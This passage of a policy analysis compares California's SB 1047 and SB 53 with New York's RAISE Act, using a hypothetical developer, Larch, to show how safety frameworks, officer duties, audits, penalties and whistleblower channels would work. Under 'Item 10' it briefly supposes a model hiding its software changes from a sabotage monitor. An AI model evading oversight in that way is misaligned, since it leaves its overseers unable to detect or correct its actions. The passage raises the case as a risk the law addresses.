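The tobacco and oil cases are good evidence for publication and outside checks, because companies in both industries misled the public about dangers their own researchers had found. They are much weaker evidence about how to organise a company. A senior officer responsible for safety might have forced the companies to publish the findings, or might have helped suppress them. The working group did not discuss that question.

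The report's shorter, more positive examples give more support to prescriptive rules. California's building codes limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches and require a depth of at least 10 inches. The working group called such standards "extremely prescriptive" and observed that people still build homes every day. It also cited seat belts and pesticide regulation, and concluded that technology can thrive under specific rules if there is a particular reason for them. However, building codes developed through a great deal of trial and error. Frontier AI had no comparable record in 2025, and Anthropic had opposed detailed rules the year before for the same reason.

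### Where the report asks for more than disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", and much of their report is about how to check and supplement what companies publish.

California's 2025 expert report calls for outsiders to assess the risks of models. It argues that thousands of people are willing to do this work, and that they have a wider range of backgrounds than a company's own staff and no commercial ties to the company. Many companies' terms of service effectively prohibit such research, so the report recommends a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest. It also recommends that companies using outside testers disclose how much time and access the testers had, whether they were paid and whether the company restricted what they could say.

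This differs from SB 1047's audit of compliance and internal controls. The report deals mainly with testing the models, and its standard of independence would exclude an auditor hired by the developer. But it mentions third-party auditing with approval in a few places. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited the working group's recommendations on third-party assessment when it proposed adding yearly compliance audits to SB 53.

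Whistleblower protection was another check. Existing laws mostly protect employees who report violations of the law, but a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Without SB 1047, the engineer at Larch who reported the shortened test could have been unprotected for this reason. The working group therefore suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a broader range of conduct. It also discussed extending protection to contractors, which would make companies more accountable but require more reporting channels.

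The report also proposes a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government, modelled on those for aircraft, vaccines and cyberattacks. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The working group advised starting with a narrow list of harms so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle, and acknowledged that in other fields many people fail to report incidents even when the law requires it.

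The report discusses internal governance only briefly. It says that oversight should extend to "internal testing and safety controls", and cites biosecurity, where rules govern research inside a laboratory whether or not anyone releases the results. It asks for more openness about safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify treating a model as safe enough. It also says that governments should give developers incentives to "create and follow through on stated safety practices", including those in their published frameworks. This supports a duty for developers to follow their own frameworks. The report neither recommends nor argues against a designated officer, a yearly signed statement or a set procedure for approving releases.

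### Criticism of the draft and the final changes

Safety advocates disagreed about the March draft. Some welcomed its support for third-party audits, while other industry critics wanted tougher compliance rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025). By contrast, the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked why California needed new regulation where existing laws could apply. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, approved of the whistleblower section and called such protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions".

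The working group received more than 60 submissions and summarised them in the final report without naming the respondents. Some thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair because AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test results voluntarily. This is a reasonable objection to any suggestion that the industries share motives, which the final report disclaims, but a weaker one to verification, since companies that publish voluntarily can stop or leave out anything inconvenient. Others pointed out that outside evaluators had no agreed standards and often could not get access to the models. Several doubted that California had the technical staff to regulate AI.

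In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues added the discussion of the First Amendment, referred to whistleblower protections for people who are not employees, and strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on computation. They gave more attention to models that companies use internally, which the public may not know exist. They added new evidence of risk, much of it from the companies' own publications. In April, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

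The working group did not adopt the tougher compliance rules that some critics had asked for.

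## SB 53 in 2025: describing governance and following the description

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy, while the working group was still writing its report. Through the spring, the bill covered two other parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for academics and startups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0.

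On 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener added safety protocols to the bill. He ended one message announcing the change with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Developers would have to publish their precautions, but the bill would not make them liable for harm their models caused.

The July text revived SB 1047's safety and security protocol but dropped the requirement to designate people to carry it out. A large developer had to describe "in specific detail" its tests, safeguards, cybersecurity and emergency plans, but it did not have to describe its internal governance.

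An earlier version of SB 53 required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model, and how it made that decision, if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. Few companies would have admitted to meeting that condition. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing that condition so that every release report would have to describe the decision process, which is more than the final Act requires.

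### The audit clause of 16 July

The committee also added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030, and approved the bill 9 to 0. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, summed up the bill by saying that companies would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

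In its analysis, the committee compared a company that assesses itself to a student grading an exam. It acknowledged that few qualified AI auditors existed and delayed the requirement to give the market four years to grow. The auditor would have had to report on two matters:

- whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and any substantial failures in the past year;
- any places where the protocol was not clear enough for the auditor to tell whether the developer had complied.

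SB 1047's auditor would have had to assess the authority of senior personnel, but the SB 53 clause did not mention them. The SB 53 auditor would have looked at a safety officer only if the company's own protocol assigned that officer duties. At Larch, the hypothetical developer, this auditor would still have found the shortened biology test, but would have had no duty to report that the head of safety answered to the head of product.

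The auditor's list of unclear passages would have put some pressure on companies to write clearly, which SB 1047 had required outright. The public would not have seen this list, because the company would have kept the full report and the Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary, which was exempt from public records requests.

### What changed in September

The audit clause lasted about seven weeks. The Assembly amended the bill on 2 September, and the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of that version, no longer lists audits among the bill's provisions. A larger rewrite on 5 September sent the bill back to Bauer-Kahan's committee, which approved it on 11 September by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

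The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the September hearing, lists the ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The loss of the audits comes first. The amendments also:

- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- simplified the disclosures and renamed the protocol a frontier AI framework;
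- let companies send their assessments of internally used models to a state office in confidence, where the July text had required publication;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The official record gives no more specific reason for dropping the audits. In July the committee had written that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener went through the main amendments without mentioning audits, and nobody asked about them. He said he had worked on the changes with stakeholders "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the last round came out of negotiations with the governor's administration.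 Newsom's staff therefore helped shape the final text, but neither man said which changes the staff had requested.

Supporters gave fuller reasons for relying on disclosure in general. Wiener called the bill "very light touch" and pointed out that the large companies had already promised to take safety measures. Billen said it would be the first law to hold them to those promises. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety programmes. The Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, praised the bill for requiring openness without prescribing technical standards.

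These are arguments against having a legislature choose the tests and safeguards. They apply less well to requiring a designated officer, since a law can require a company to put someone in charge without specifying which tests that person must run. None of the supporters or opponents quoted in the committee's analyses discussed that option.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail required in the framework, but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill outright, complained about the burden of planning for speculative misuse. It also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in this bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the floor analysis of the 5 September text, called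 the bill "extremely light-touch". July's committee analysis had called it "light-touch".

The amendments also made the bill stricter in some respects. By 2 September, it required companies to comply with their protocol as well as "write, implement, and publish" it. By 5 September, it also required the framework to cover internal governance practices and the company to review it every year. The final text therefore binds companies more firmly to their own documents than the July text did, but it no longer requires anyone to check that they comply.

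### The ten subjects of a framework

Section 22757.12(a) of the final Act requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects:

1. incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
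4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone;
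9. instituting internal governance practices to ensure that the company carries out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

The Act sets no standard for any of these items. For example, the company chooses its own thresholds (item 2) and its own outside testers (item 5). Items 4, 9 and 10 have the most to do with internal governance.

#### Item 4: the decision to deploy or use a model

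Item 4 presupposes that someone in the company reviews the safety evidence before deciding whether to deploy a model. The company chooses who decides, how long the review takes and whether a bad result prevents the release. It could write in its framework that the chief executive reads a summary of the tests and then decides as she thinks best.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so Larch could send a model to its three biologists for testing without first going through the review.

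The Act does not define "extensively". Ten engineers at Larch trying out a new model for a week is probably not extensive use, but using the model to write most of the company's code surely is. Between those extremes, a company can set the threshold in its own framework, and a careful one would, perhaps by number of users or by what the model has permission to change.

The July text would have required companies to explain the decision process again with each model, or confirm that an earlier explanation still held. Under the final Act, the company describes its approach once, in the framework. With each new model, a large developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. If the framework requires an officer's approval, that approval is presumably one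 of these steps and the report should mention it; otherwise, the company has no required approval to report.

A decision to use a model internally leaves even less of a public record, because the company must publish a report only when it deploys the model.

#### Item 10: risk from internal use

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Suppose Larch has its newest model write software for the next one, while a second program monitors the work for signs of sabotage. If the model found a way to hide its changes from the monitor, it would be "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a risk that item 10 names. Larch's framework has to describe how the company assesses and manages that risk.

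A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates in writing. The agency must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The trade associations still called the three-month schedule unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries.

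Outsiders can therefore read about Larch's method but not its findings. The agency must review the incident reports that developers file, but the Act does not require it to review the summaries on internal use.

#### Item 9: internal governance practices

Item 9 is SB 53's only counterpart to SB 1047's designated senior personnel. It does not mention officers, committees or boards, but it does specify that the governance is meant to ensure that the company carries out the other processes in its framework. An essay on corporate values would not address that purpose, because it would not explain how the company makes sure that the tests happen.

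There is some support for reading SB 53 as allowing a company to state that it has no governance practices. The company has to describe how it "approaches" governance, and "approaches" is a loose word. The committee also wrote that the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. If the answer to "whether" can be no, a company with no governance practices could comply by saying so.

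The wording of the Act favours the opposite view, which seems the better reading. The July draft referred to how, "if at all", a developer excluded some models from its protocol, and the final list contains no such phrase. The Act also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". A document that disclaims any internal organisation of safety work would arguably not be a framework, so a company that published one would not have complied. But this reading would not help the public much, because a company that wanted to avoid committing itself could write one bland sentence about its governance and avoid the argument.

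### Following the framework, and the price of not doing so

The four verbs create separate duties. Suppose Larch's revenue has passed $500 million and its framework promises that a safety committee will meet before each release. Larch writes the framework by producing the document, and publishes it by posting the text clearly and conspicuously on its website. It implements the framework by appointing the committee's members and giving them access to the test results. It complies by holding the meeting before every release. If it skips the meeting even once, it breaks the law, even though the committee still exists.

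The word "implement" alone might have covered the skipped meeting. SB 53 also says "comply with" and penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so Larch cannot argue that having a committee is enough.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers press releases as well as formal reports, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Act does not require a yearly statement of compliance or an officer to sign one. A company that makes only the statements the Act requires gives the Attorney General fewer statements to test.

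The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Unlike SB 1047, the Act does not require harm or an imminent threat before a company owes a penalty. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that departs from its framework by honest mistake is still in breach, though the penalty should be lower.

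The September amendments are usually described as a cut in penalties, and for the worst conduct they were. The July committee text had three tiers:

| Violation | July committee text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | up to $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | up to $100,000 | up to $1 million |
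| Knowing, with such a risk | up to $1 million the first time, then up to $10 million each time | up to $1 million |

Three knowing and dangerous violations could have cost a company $21 million under the July text ($1 million + $10 million + $10 million), and can now cost $3 million (3 × $1 million). But a company that knowingly skips a harmless formality now risks ten times as much as before. The trade associations objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked, unsuccessfully, for 60 days to correct violations.

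The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller percentage for a larger company. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so four releases without a promised meeting might be four violations or one continuing failure. It also does not expressly allow the Attorney General to seek a court order requiring a company to follow its framework, which SB 1047 would have allowed. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill, and told legislators that it would need new funding. It made this estimate when it was still due to receive the incident reports.

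### Three sentences Larch could write

Larch's lawyers are drafting the passage on release decisions and governance. They have three candidates.

| Sentence in the framework | What an outsider could check | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| "The head of safety must approve each release in writing." | Whether the post exists and who holds it; whether the release report mentions an approval; with access to the files, whether a signed approval predates the release | A single release without written approval |
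| "The safety committee considers catastrophic risk before each release." | Whether the committee exists; with access to the minutes, whether it discussed the subject in time | A release that the committee did not discuss, but not a release against its advice |
| "Larch maintains appropriate governance." | Almost nothing | Having no governance at all, or something close to it |

Suppose the head of safety objects to a launch on 1 April because the tests are unfinished, and the head of product goes ahead anyway. Under the first sentence, Larch breaks the law that day. The Attorney General has to prove only the release date and the lack of a signed approval, not that the model was dangerous or that the head of safety was right.

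Under the second sentence, Larch's compliance depends on whether the committee met and considered the risk. A meeting on 31 March at which the committee heard her objection for ten minutes and moved on would be enough. Larch would comply even if it launched after a unanimous vote against the launch, because the sentence does not give the committee a veto.

To enforce the third sentence, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that governance is not "appropriate" if the head of product can overrule the head of safety. Larch would call experts to testify that many well-run companies leave such decisions to commercial managers.

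None of the sentences gives the public access to the crucial records. Approvals and minutes stay in the company's files unless an employee reports a problem or the Attorney General investigates. If someone does obtain the records, the first sentence makes them decisive.

It is also the riskiest sentence for Larch, because each release gives the company another chance to break the promise. If Larch breaks it and then writes in its release report that it followed the framework, it has probably made a false statement too, and the penalties for that launch could reach $2 million. Precision does help a company that keeps its promises, since Larch could answer an accusation by producing the signed approval. But the Attorney General has to prove the case, and a lawyer who thinks only about penalties would recommend the third sentence.

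Two provisions in the July text, both later removed, would have counted against the third sentence of Larch's framework. One would have required a description "in specific detail", which the sentence does not give. The other would have required an auditor, from 2030, to list the sentence as too unclear to check. Without these provisions, the Attorney General's best argument is that "appropriate governance" does not describe how Larch approaches anything, so the framework does not comply. That argument is reasonable for the third sentence but would be hard to make against the second, which at least identifies a body and a task.

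### Changing the framework

If Larch chose the first sentence and later regretted it, it could remove the requirement. A large developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Act sets no standard for the justification and does not require anyone outside the company to accept it, so "Written approvals delayed our releases" would be enough. Larch could not, however, say it had moved the approval to its board if it had not, because that would be a false statement about how it manages risk.

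Larch could even abolish the post in this way. The public would learn of the change and could compare the reason with recent events at the company, but nobody could reverse it.

The Act does not settle whether a change to the framework takes effect before it is published. Suppose Larch deletes the sentence on 31 March, releases the model on 1 April without approval and publishes the new framework on 30 April. Larch could argue that the 30-day rule implies that a change takes effect before publication. The Attorney General could reply that a company must comply with the framework it has published, so the old version applied on 1 April. A cautious company would publish the new framework before releasing the model. In any case, amending the framework cannot excuse a breach that has already happened.

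Item 6 requires a company to describe how it revisits and updates its framework, and the company can use that description to make its own promises harder to abandon. If Larch writes that only its board may approve changes, a manager who deletes a sentence without the board's approval puts the company in breach. But SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's reasonable care test, under which a court could have counted a weakened protocol against the company.

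The yearly review requirement adds little. The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to publish the result, and missing a review carries a penalty only if the company committed to the review in its framework.

Companies may also redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Larch could remove details of its biology tests, but it would have difficulty justifying the removal of the title of the person who approves releases as protection of a trade secret.

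### The reporting channel

The Act still prescribes one internal structure directly. Every large frontier developer must have "a reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can make anonymous, good-faith reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or of violations of the Act's transparency rules.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's requirements for monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly reports to officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. Directors have no duty to act on the quarterly reports, but after receiving them they cannot later claim they were not informed.

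The final Act opens the channel to fewer people than earlier versions did. It defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, while the July text included contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers, board members and corporate officers. An engineer on Larch's biology tests would qualify, but the three outside biologists would not, nor would a saleswoman who overheard the head of product boast about a skipped approval.

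The saleswoman has some protection under older law. California already prohibits retaliation against employees who report violations of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees it does not cover. Because a large developer must now comply with its framework, any employee can report a breach of the framework as a violation of the law. This protection also depends on how the company drafts its framework. The saleswoman can report a violation if Larch's framework requires written approval, but she may have nothing unlawful to report if Larch promises only appropriate governance.

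The Act also supports covered employees in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

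The consequences for a company that never sets up the channel are less clear. The requirement is in the Labor Code, while the $1 million penalties apply to the transparency rules in the Business and Professions Code. The California Legislature's floor analysis noted that the bill did not clearly specify who would enforce the whistleblower protections. A covered employee could sue, but one who wants to stay anonymous would find it hard to do so.

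## New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to March 2026: an officer requirement adopted and replaced

Alex Bores, the state Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave the leading AI companies a first draft in about October 2024, around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They got a second draft that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some companies engaged with the details. Bores said some Californian venture capital firms proposed no edits and later spent money trying to defeat the bill. He wanted a law because he thought companies had not kept to the spirit of promises they made to the White House in 2023.

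In a memo on the bill, which MultiState quotes, Bores said that AI laboratories needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill no longer included the third-party review or the protection for employees when the legislature voted on it.

### The March 2025 bill

Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S6953, on 27 March 2025. Much of its wording came from SB 1047. S6953 required large developers to implement and publish a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to state its requirements clearly enough that a third party could readily tell whether the company had followed them, describe how the company would meet its legal obligations, and "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

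The bill also copied SB 1047's yearly audit. It required the auditor to list any breaches, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The company had to publish the signed report with redactions. A company would have needed an auditor when the law took effect or 90 days after it first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. Both of California's audit clauses would have given companies more time.

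Gounardes and Bores left out two governance provisions that companies had attacked in California. Their bill did not require an officer to sign a yearly statement, and it required auditors to follow only "best practices" rather than binding rules written by a state agency.

The bill would have required a company about to train its first large model to publish a shorter protocol before training began. The company could omit the testing procedures, but it would still have had to designate someone to be in charge.

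The employee section prohibited retaliation against anyone who told the company or the Attorney General about a serious risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. It covered contractors and unpaid advisers working on those risks, as well as corporate officers. A company that retaliated could owe each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation. Neither this bill nor any later version of the RAISE Act required an anonymous internal reporting channel like SB 1047's.

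### What passed in June, and where it put the officer

S6953-B, the text that both houses passed on 12 June 2025, had no audit requirement, no employee section and no early duty for newcomers. MultiState reports that Bores's office dropped the employee section because it believed existing New York labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. MultiState does not say why the audit requirement was dropped.

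The audit and the employee protections were in the March bill, but the legislature never passed them. Some later summaries are wrong about this. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the audit as part of the law Hochul signed.

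The June text kept the designation of senior personnel where the March text had put it, in the definition of a safety and security protocol rather than among the developer's duties. Section 1421 required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. Section 1420 defined the protocol as a document that did five things, the last of which was to designate senior personnel. The bill did not separately require a company to appoint anyone. SB 1047 had made the designation part of a developer's duty to ensure that staff followed the protocol.

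A document that did only the first four would therefore not have been a safety and security protocol, however good its testing procedures were. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, had published forty pages on biology tests and cybersecurity without putting anyone in charge, and had then released a model, it would have deployed the model without the protocol that section 1421 required. Violations of section 1421 carried penalties, so the definition made the designation legally enforceable.

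The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of section 1421 without showing that anyone had been harmed or was in danger. Under SB 1047's final text, failing to designate anyone would probably have carried no civil penalty. Larch could have argued that a forty-page protocol missing one line was still a protocol, and the court would have had to base the penalty on the severity of the violation. But the Attorney General could also have asked the court to order Larch to fill the post.

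The placement had other effects:

- The duty began at deployment, so Larch could have trained a model for months with nobody designated. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, apart from training, evaluation and legal compliance, so Larch would have needed to designate someone before its engineers used the model for ordinary work.
- The designation was part of a document that Larch had to publish. The June text newly allowed redactions to protect employees' privacy, which might have covered a person's name but would hardly have covered a job title. The Attorney General could see nearly everything on request.
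- Replacing the head of safety with the head of product would have meant changing the protocol. If the yearly review led to a change like that and it was material, Larch would have had to publish the new version.

New York's definition made the designated person "responsible for ensuring compliance" but gave them no tasks. SB 1047's designated personnel had to oversee the staff working on the model, and to monitor and report on how they carried out the protocol. Without the audit, no outsider would have asked whether New York's designated person had any power to ensure compliance. Larch could have designated a head of safety who reported to the head of product and had never delayed a launch.

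The June text also omitted the March bill's requirement that outsiders be able to check whether the company had followed its protocol. This omission would have made it harder to assess how well the designated person did the job, because it is difficult to hold someone responsible for complying with a vague document.

### The governor's rewrite

After the vote, the bill's opponents turned to Governor Hochul. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and had spent over $100,000 since June on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills. The Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill had no clear policy rationale or demonstrated urgency. Alphabet and Meta also focused their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's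 *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

On Tuesday 9 December, Hochul sent the legislature her proposed changes. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported from people who had seen the document that she had crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text close to SB 53. The journalist Issie Lapowsky gave the same account in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, and one of Lapowsky's sources described the governor's message as "take it or leave it". The proposal removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

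In their deal with Hochul on 19 December 2025, legislators got back the 72-hour deadline and won a new state office and more demanding wording for the safety document, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, they also won a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, although Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. They did not get back the ban on unsafe releases or the test based on computing costs.

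None of these accounts lists the requirement to designate senior personnel among the points in dispute. It seems to have disappeared because the governor chose California's text as the new base, and California had dropped its own officer requirement months earlier. The Assembly introduced the amending bill, A9449, on 6 January 2026, and the second house passed it on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The June text, including its officer requirement, may have been in force before Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, but too briefly to matter.

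#### The governor's reasons

Hochul gave her official reason in the memorandum she issued when signing the original bill. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her as writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She said she had agreed with the legislature on clarifications, including a requirement for frameworks "with standardized criteria".

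This complaint has some merit. The June text required "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce risk, and it set no standard for either word. SB 53 at least lists ten subjects for a company to write about. On internal governance, however, the June text's "designate senior personnel" was more specific than its replacement, "instituting internal governance practices". The earlier phrase leaves out a good deal, but a company can tell whether it has complied.

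Hochul publicly emphasised consistency between states, saying the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind (quoted in Government Technology). The trade association Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing on similar grounds, saying alignment with California would reduce "patchwork policy".

Supporters of the original bill suspected Hochul of a political motive. In the week of the rewrite, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one source told Lapowsky. The fund also donated to Hochul's re-election campaign, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed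 the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her.

But Bores had also held a fundraiser for Hochul that raised $250,000, and Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. The rewrite did give the industry much of what it wanted. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies had been urging a text closer to SB 53. Hochul and the companies favoured the same text, but that doesn't show that the money persuaded her. Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

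The sponsors described the outcome as a win. Gounardes told the news outlet City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", as Route Fifty reported. Their joint announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), mentioned the new office, the rule on detail and the higher fines, but not the loss of the officer requirement.

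#### The executive order

On 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her rewrite, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. It also provides for a litigation task force and restrictions on federal funding to states that enforce certain AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

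The rewrite came before the order, so the order cannot have caused it directly. Trump had said earlier that week that he would sign such an order, so Hochul may have expected it, but she does not give it as a reason in her memorandum. When she signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, she presented herself as an opponent of the order. According to Route Fifty, she wrote on X that she cared about protecting people from AI's harms and the federal government did not. Berman and Oberfield called the signing an act of defiance.

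A state law stays in force despite an executive order unless the federal government persuades a court that the law is invalid or Congress overrides it. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to argue, among other things, that the required disclosures are compelled speech, the First Amendment problem that California's working group had considered. The government could also argue that the law regulates business conducted in other states. New York's final text applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit may give it a better chance in court than SB 53.

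### "Handles" and "in detail"

The final law, S8828 in the Senate, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, including internal governance practices. The RAISE Act's three main versions treat governance as follows:

| | March 2025 bill | Passed in June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
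|---|---|---|---|
| Designated senior personnel | required, in the definition of the protocol | required, in the definition of the protocol | not required |
| Description of internal governance | how the company will meet its obligations | no separate item | "in detail", how the company handles it |
| Outside audit | every year | none | none |
| Ban on retaliation against employees | yes | none | none |
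| Internal reporting channel | none | none | none |
| Contact persons for the state | none | none | three |

California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" the ten subjects. New York requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. According to Route Fifty, the legislators won both changes in the December negotiation. The June bill required detail only about testing, so the final law requires more on this point.

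When a legislature copies a law but changes a few words, courts usually assume it meant the changes to matter. The three sentences that Larch's lawyers considered for their Californian framework show how much the changes matter.

The vaguest statement was "Larch maintains appropriate governance." New York's Attorney General has a simpler case against Larch over this sentence than California's does. The sentence contains no detail, so Larch has failed to publish a compliant document, which New York's law penalizes. New York would not have to prove that Larch's governance was bad or call experts on what "appropriate" means.

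The second was "The safety committee considers catastrophic risk before each release." It identifies a body and a task, which is probably enough in California. In New York, the Attorney General could point out that it omits who sits on the committee, what the members see and what happens if they object. A judge might well agree that a description without those facts is not detailed.

"The head of safety must approve each release in writing" would be better, because it specifies who decides and how. Larch would also be wise to add what happens when she is away or the chief executive disagrees with her.

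The word "handles" also makes it harder for a company to describe only its intentions. If Larch wrote that it "aims to give safety staff a strong voice in release decisions", it would arguably be describing an approach, but not how it handles those decisions, because a reader could not tell what happens when the safety staff object. A company can still comply if it handles the matter badly, as long as it describes its procedure clearly. For example, it could write that "the head of product decides, after a ten-minute conversation with the head of safety".

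Larch would have some defences. The law doesn't define "in detail", and courts are often reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning it could not have known. Larch could also write a detailed framework that committed it to little, for example by saying that the head of safety "ordinarily" approves releases and listing the usual agenda. If she then missed one approval, Larch would say that the framework allowed for exceptions.

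The June text required every large developer to put a senior person in charge, and the final law has no such rule. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless considers the June protocol "less prescriptive about governance and mitigation practices" than the framework that replaced it. That is fair if it refers to how much a company has to write, since the framework must cover ten subjects, including governance, but it is misleading about what a company has to do.

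Companies covered by both laws will probably publish one framework for both states. From January 2027, that framework would have to meet New York's standard, so Californian readers would also get the extra detail.

### A person to contact

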